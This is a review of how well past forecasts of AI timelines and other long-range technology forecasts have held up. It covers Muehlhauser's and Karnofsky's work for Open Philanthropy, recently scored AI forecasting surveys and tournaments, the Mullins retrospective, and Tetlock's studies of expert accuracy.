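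Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) explains that their public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction rested on an expert's intuition. As a result, Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

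When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields, the groups no longer looked alike. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. The groups are small, but these results don't support the view that knowing the field makes no difference to a forecast.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared all the predictions with the 15 that had already failed, found the two groups similar, and inferred that recent forecasts probably contained the same errors. AI Impacts identified a selection bias in this argument. Suppose that in 1990 three people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012, the first two predictions would have failed, but the third could still come true. Failed predictions therefore have shorter timelines, on average, than all the predictions made at the same time. If the failed predictions match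 the whole collection, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones, which weakens the inference.

Some reason for pessimism remains. AI Impacts directly compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found that people in both periods put AI about equally far in the future. This could mean that forecasters weren't learning much from events, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for them to diverge.

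Despite these corrections, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still calls the 15-to-25-year pattern a persistent bias among experts, and notes that the 2023 survey of AI researchers fits it. But the 2016 and 2022 surveys put high-level machine intelligence well outside that range, as did about two thirds of the "expert" predictions in the original data.

### Would a careful analyst have been fooled?

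Muehlhauser also asked what he would have concluded if he had been studying AI for a funder in the 1960s. He looked for critics he could have read at the time.

Muehlhauser wouldn't have been impressed by Mortimer Taube, a librarian who published a book against AI in 1961. Taube argued that machine intelligence conflicts with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. Muehlhauser, who gave up on the book after four chapters, replies that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so machines might be too.

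In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the day, which relied on explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Muehlhauser had expected little from a philosopher who wrote his dissertation on Heidegger, but he came to think that Dreyfus was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded to the report, and often misrepresented it when they did. Muehlhauser ran out of time to explain which of Dreyfus's arguments hold up, but he found similarly favourable assessments in other work, including *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014).

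Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth conference and was more prominent than Simon or Minsky. In 1961 he said that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components share each function, and that it might be very hard to invent. This is a fairly good description of the neural networks that eventually worked. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future".

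At the same 1961 discussion, John Pierce of Bell Labs, who admitted he was no computer expert, said he was "not at all converted" by McCarthy's case for optimism. When Minsky offered bets on what a computer of the time could eventually do with the right program, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait.

Muehlhauser concludes that if he had studied AI at the time for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours of study, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus.

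Hindsight makes it hard to be confident that an analyst in 1965 would have sided with Dreyfus over the experts. Muehlhauser admits that he can never know what it was like to read Dreyfus without knowing what happened over the next fifty years. Hindsight also influenced what he read, since Dreyfus is famous today partly because events went his way, and Dreyfus's report led Muehlhauser to Shannon's remarks. An analyst in 1965 might have read Taube instead and decided that the critics were confused, or assumed that Dreyfus had made some technical mistake because the experts dismissed him. The analyst would also have had less reason to distrust experts, since most of the research on their poor forecasting came later.

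The 1972 survey is a fairer test, because the respondents didn't know how things would turn out. About three quarters of them expected HLMI to take more than twenty years, so an analyst who asked widely would have found plenty of doubt. But AI had had several disappointments by then, so the survey can't show that 40 hours would have been enough in 1962.

### Karnofsky and the "false alarms"

The study soon became useful to Open Philanthropy, which in May 2016 was about to make AI risk a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) argued that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some people had told him to discount researchers' views heavily because of past "false alarms".

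Drawing on Muehlhauser's work, Karnofsky replied that there had been at least one period of over-optimism, but that he saw little sign of another since the 1970s. He would still discount researchers' views somewhat, because people tend to be too enthusiastic about their own field, but the history gave him little reason to discount them more. He also saw a "substantial chance" that Open Philanthropy would have believed the early hype, which Muehlhauser thought less likely. He added that the early forecasts, though wrong, may have been reasonable given what people knew.

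This answers the claim that AI has a long record of false alarms. But if researchers have been seriously optimistic about HLMI only once before, and were wrong, that one case is very weak evidence about what to expect when they become optimistic again. Karnofsky therefore had to base his 10% estimate on other evidence, mainly long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about which problems in AI remained unsolved. The false-alarm objection also does little to weaken his conclusion. Someone who halved his estimate because of the mistaken optimism of the 1960s would still see a 5% chance of an industrial revolution within 20 years, which is plenty to interest a funder that looks for unlikely but very large successes.

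### Forecasts that can now be scored

Many forecasts about AI made since 2016 have come due, so people can now assess AI forecasting without relying on predictions from the 1960s. Unlike the earlier forecasters, recent ones have tended to underestimate what AI systems would be able to do, though not in every study.

The 2016 survey of AI researchers covered 32 specific milestones as well as HLMI. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that the researchers had expected about nine of the milestones by early 2023 and that ten had happened. He calculated a Brier score of 0.19 for their forecasts. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Multiplying or dividing all their predicted waiting times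 by 1.5 would have made the score worse.

So these researchers showed no general bias towards hype or caution, but they weren't especially accurate. Someone who knew that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, but not which ones, could have given each a 31% chance and scored about 0.21. AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

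In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed the 69 questions with clear answers by mid-2023 and again found no bias on average, but forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of new papers. The benchmark questions probably matter more here, because some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that do little AI work.

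The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports much larger errors. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. These are the probabilities they gave to what AI actually achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
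|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Four unlikely results in the same direction suggest a bias, though a single outcome given a 2.3% chance could be bad luck. The same advances in language models contributed to all four, however, so they aren't independent tests. The participants weren't cautious about technology in general, since they expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The institute also found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and people's views on long-term risks, so the accuracy scores can't be used to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

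*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes similar underestimates in forecasting contests run by Steinhardt, one of Karnofsky's three advisers. Forecasters in 2021 expected slower progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks than occurred, and they made the same mistake in a follow-up contest for 2023.

People who already expected rapid progress have made better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 forecasters, half of whom thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were slightly too optimistic about one coding benchmark and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity one. They also expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the real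 figure was $30.4 billion.

By 2026, AI had progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts were somewhat closer. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, because what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. However, most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP and employment yet.

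The worst misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those in September 2026. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". An analyst who had sought out sceptics, as Muehlhauser advised based on the history of the 1960s, would have done worse on this question than one who had talked only to enthusiasts.

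## Scoring long-range forecasts after the fact

Most AI forecasts scored so far looked a few years ahead, while an AI timeline can span half a century. To learn how well people forecast over such long periods, Muehlhauser looked outside AI for old forecasts whose dates had passed.

### "The Year 2000"

In a 2016 note, Muehlhauser examined a famous set of long-range forecasts, the 1967 book *The Year 2000* by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had turned to forecasting. One biographer calls the book the most important work in professional futurology. It lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century.

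Albright (2002) had already asked eight experts to grade the list on a five-point scale from "Bingo" through "Okay" to "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts received an average grade of "Okay" or better, which counted as accurate. The panel gave its best grades to forecasts like cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were graded near the bottom.

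About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with about half or fewer in every other field. Albright attributes this to the steady fall in computing's cost and rise in its capability, which were already under way in 1967, so forecasters only had to extend the trend. That is some support for trend extrapolation, though it is easier to identify lasting trends in hindsight. Spaceflight was also advancing fast in 1967, but that pace did not last.

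Muehlhauser thought Albright's method was reasonable enough that he didn't regrade the forecasts himself. He concluded that it was hard to tell whether 45% was a good result. Nobody had polled other experts in 1967 on the same 100 innovations, so we don't know how obvious the successes looked at the time.

Muehlhauser was more confident that Kahn and Wiener had been too sure of themselves. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. On the harshest reading, they expected at least 90 successes and got 45. On a milder reading, they gave each of those 90 or so innovations a probability of perhaps 65–90%, so even at the low end they should have expected about 58 successes.

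Muehlhauser prefers the harsh reading because Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%. He infers that they gave everything on the main list a probability above 83%. That seems too strict, since one list can be less likely than another overall even if some of their probabilities overlap. But Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on either reading.

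### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser intended his 2019 report to cover much more than one book. He looked for studies that had scored large collections of long-range forecasts, and considered scoring some himself. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much of value from them, and he gave seven reasons.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but nobody can say how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (the real figure was about 370). One remedy for vagueness is to name a judge in advance and forecast the judge's verdict, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts did in 2026 when they forecast their own panel's view. Muehlhauser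 notes that this is often too expensive, and that a judge may be unwilling or unable to give a verdict decades later.

Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers found two sources for the true number, but the sources disagreed substantially and one counted from age 15. Other forecasts concern Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer exist.

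Forecasters also rarely put a number on their confidence, so nobody can measure their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Words like "likely" are too vague to replace numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance". The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against success.

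Good calibration alone doesn't show skill, because someone who gives a 50% chance of heads on every coin toss will be perfectly calibrated. Judging a forecaster's skill requires a comparison. This could be a baseline, such as the accuracy of a simple trend line on the same questions, or a null model, which estimates how well random guesses would do. If a question offers three possible answers, a random guess is right a third of the time, but there is no obvious random guess for a statement like "sophisticated, high-IQ machines will exist in 2000". Old studies also seldom included a baseline.

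It's also unclear how hard the forecasters were trying to be accurate. In *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), a professional futurist recalls writing a 1997 book about the year 2025. The 18 organisations that paid for the project wanted the team's best attempt to describe 2025, but the stated goal was to challenge how the clients thought. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check their forecasts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is an exception. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space that run to 2050, and in *Predictions Scorecard* (2019) he began grading them in public, planning to do so every year.

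The last two reasons concern what a reader could learn even from well-scored forecasts. First, if one method did better than another, that may be because the people who used it had easier questions or more skill, since hardly any study assigned methods at random. Second, the forecasters may have been in a very different position from the reader. Many of Open Philanthropy's staff had practised calibration for hours, which probably gave them an advantage over most earlier forecasters. But they wrote their forecasts quickly while filling in grant paperwork, and the events they forecast often had no clear precedent.

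### The study that Open Philanthropy commissioned

Muehlhauser found one team whose methods were unusually transparent. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found that only two mattered, the method and the forecasting horizon. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods, and when they covered shorter horizons. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. In a larger follow-up from 2012, six of eight methods did better than a random guess, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

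Open Philanthropy paid the same group to repeat the exercise with long-range forecasts only, and on subjects besides technology. The result was Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. The team registered its plan publicly beforehand and aimed to check at least 400 forecasts. It extracted 769 from 16 documents, nearly all published between the 1960s and 1990, and could check 435. It counted 152 of those (35%) as successes under its rules.

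The scoring rules cause problems. Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of *when* something would first happen, and counted it as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecasting horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 about 2000 had a ten-year horizon, so the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

In 1975, NASA forecast which large antennas its deep-space stations in California, Spain and Australia would have in 1985. Mullins's researchers found that the stations had already had those antennas in 1972. The allowed window was 1982 to 1988, so they marked the forecast as a failure with an error of 13 years. But NASA had described what would be there in 1985, and it doesn't matter when the antennas first arrived. (The forecast may have been wrong anyway. The researchers' notes mention that the Spanish antenna grew from 26 to 34 metres in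 1980.)

A set of 1978 forecasts about women's employment shows how arbitrary the results can be. The forecast for Canada was that 55.2% of working-age women would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, so the forecast was decent, only 3.3 percentage points too low. But it failed by a year, because the 12-year horizon gave a window of 1986 to 1994 and Canada had reached 55% in 1985. The forecast for Britain was also too low, but it passed because Britain reached the predicted level in 1987. The forecast for Sweden was only about 2% too high, but it failed because Sweden never quite reached the predicted level.

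Some statements can't be read as predictions of when something will happen. Mullins's appendix says the data contained no negative forecasts, but Muehlhauser found one, that fusion power would *not* be a significant source of energy in 2000.

Mullins concluded that every method did better than guessing and that trend analysis did better than experts. These are the success rates for the five methods with more than a handful of forecasts, after the removal of 12 extreme misses:

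| Method | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 49% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 42% |
| Models | 107 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 128 | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% |

The comparison with guessing depends on a null model that put the success rate of a random guess at 21%. For a forecast *t* years ahead, the allowed window is 1 + 0.6*t* years wide. Mullins assumed that the event was equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year period, so a guess succeeds with probability (1 + 0.6*t*)/59. Averaged over horizons from 1 to 36 years, this is about 21%. The 59 years are the longest horizon in the data plus the largest error that Mullins kept. The same formula gives 12% for a 100-year period, which would make experts appear to beat chance, and 30% for a 40-year period, which would make scenarios barely match it. Muehlhauser says he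 doesn't find the null models in this study or in Fye and colleagues convincing, and this dependence on the chosen period may be part of the reason.

The test's logic is also mistaken. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, and rejected that assumption only if the data clearly contradicted it. Experts scored below 21%, but not by enough to rule out bad luck, so Mullins still counted them among the methods that "perform better than a random guess". Failing to show that experts are worse than chance is not evidence that they are better. The other four methods in the table would pass a correct test, if one accepts the 21% figure.

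The gap between trends and experts is large, and it matches the earlier finding Muehlhauser cited in his review of AI timelines. But all except one of the expert forecasts come from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, which is the source of the "reliable weather forecasts" and the "high-IQ machines", so the table may reflect that report more than experts in general. The RAND experts also weren't good at predicting *whether* events would happen, which had been the experts' strength in 2013. Only 19 of the 58 predicted events had occurred, the lowest share of the five methods.

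Mullins also found that longer-range forecasts were no less accurate. Ten-year forecasts succeeded 34% of the time and forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded 37%, which seems to contradict Fye and colleagues. However, the window for counting a forecast as a success grows with its range, from seven years for a ten-year forecast to 19 for a thirty-year one. By Mullins's own formula, a random guess succeeds 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. Relative to guessing, the ten-year forecasts did much better than the longer ones.

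Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, but he thinks its spreadsheets may be useful to someone who wants to score the forecasts another way.

### Did Tetlock's experts decline to chance?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by designing his studies before the forecasts came due. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked experts precise questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. They gave probabilities, which he then scored.

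People often cite Tetlock's work for the claim that the accuracy of expert predictions falls to chance within five years. Tetlock has written that it declined "toward chance five years out", and that nobody can foresee much beyond the obvious ten years ahead. Muehlhauser reexamined the 2005 scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected.

Tetlock reported a calibration score and a discrimination score. The calibration score measures the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Lower is better, and the score's square root gives the average gap. The discrimination score measures how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from those that didn't, and higher is better. Someone who always gives each of three equally common outcomes a one-third chance has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Multiplying the discrimination score by six gives roughly the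 share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasters predicted.

| Forecasts | Calibration score | Average gap | Discrimination score | Variation predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | .023 | 15 points | .027 | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | .026 | 16 points | .021 | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | .024 | 15 points | .023 | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | .020 | 14 points | .021 | 13% |

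Experts' discrimination was slightly worse at longer range but still well above zero. They lost their lead over non-experts, who were better calibrated on the long-term questions. The experts' starting score was also low, at 16%. The slogan exaggerates how fast experts decline, but it is right that they can't forecast very far ahead.

Tetlock's "long-term" forecasts mostly looked three to five years ahead. He had also asked some questions about events 10 and 25 years away, but only a few of the ten-year ones had come due by 2005. His scores therefore can't show how accurate forecasts are over the longer periods that Muehlhauser cares about.

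Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project compared ordinary forecasters with superforecasters. Most of its forecasts looked one to six months ahead, but Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from an unpublished report to the project's government sponsor that shows accuracy by how far ahead forecasters were looking. The chart measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a forecaster rated an event that happened as more likely than one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly at chance. Superforecasters were substantially better, and about as accurate as they were at 125 days.

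Muehlhauser says this is "at least compatible" with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods. But the chart covers only a little over a year, so it is also compatible with many other patterns over ten years. Questions settled within about a year also tend to concern existing situations, while ten-year questions may depend on governments or technologies that don't exist yet. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, later studied accuracy at different horizons using forecasts from the website PredictionBook, but the data supported only limited conclusions.

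### It depends on the question

When Muehlhauser's report appeared on LessWrong, a commenter who had spent years trading in prediction markets objected that its central question has no answer. The commenter argued that predictability depends on the question, since the sun will almost certainly exist in ten years but nobody knows how a coin flipped then will land. An average over all possible questions would therefore be meaningless, in the commenter's view.

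The scored forecasts mostly support the commenter. In 1969 the United Nations forecast a world population of 6.112 billion in 2000, and the figure in Mullins's data is 6.118 billion. Most people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born or soon would be, and birth rates change slowly. Yet only 17 of the 40 forecasts checked from the same UN report succeeded by Mullins's rule, so even population isn't always easy to forecast.

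Kott and Perconti's *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018) examined forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. Experts rated their average accuracy at 0.76, far better than Kahn and Wiener's 45%, although accuracy varied widely by type of technology. Military equipment takes decades to develop and stays in service for decades more, which may have made the forecasts more accurate.

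The form of the question matters as well as the subject. Economic forecasts did worst in Mullins's study, with a success rate of 18%. But Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested statistical models at horizons of up to 50 years and found that several were well calibrated. For economic growth, inflation and productivity, ranges meant to contain the true value 68% of the time did so in about 68% of cases in the median country. Most of Mullins's forecasters had named a single figure, while the models gave ranges, which can be well calibrated but too wide to be useful for planning.

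If the objection is right, a good record on population or weapons is weak evidence of skill at forecasting a technology that nobody has built before. Muehlhauser's project still has a point, since a funder wants to know about the kinds of question it faces. He excluded studies limited to a few well-measured economic or environmental variables because he wanted evidence on a more varied set.

### Scores published since 2019

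Since March 2023, Muehlhauser's report has referred readers to a paper published that year by Tetlock and colleagues, which scores forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where expertise hadn't helped at short range. The results contradict the idea that nobody can forecast anything ten years ahead, but only for some questions, and Tetlock's team had deliberately picked slow-changing variables to give forecasters a fair chance.

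The record of individual futurists is more disputed. In 2022 Karnofsky argued that it looked fine, based on work he had commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research, which scored old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He thought their results, though not brilliant, were good enough that one shouldn't dismiss long-range forecasts in general. The programmer and blogger Dan Luu disagreed later that year. He reviewed the predictions of a number of well-known futurists, found that most of them were right no more than about a tenth of the time, and thought that Karnofsky's evidence had been graded too generously. Ray Kurzweil, who did badly in Luu's review, had earlier put his own success rate at 78%. When predictions are vague and there is no baseline, the result can depend on the grader's standards, a problem Muehlhauser had described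 in 2019.

Open Philanthropy also began to publish scores for its own forecasts, as Muehlhauser had hoped. Prieto, who analysed the Metaculus tournament on AI, reported in 2022 on several hundred predictions that staff had made about grants. The staff were fairly well calibrated overall, but only modestly more accurate than if they had answered 50% every time. In most cases, the person who made a prediction also scored it. The scores did not yet cover ten-year forecasts, because the organisation had not been recording predictions for that long.
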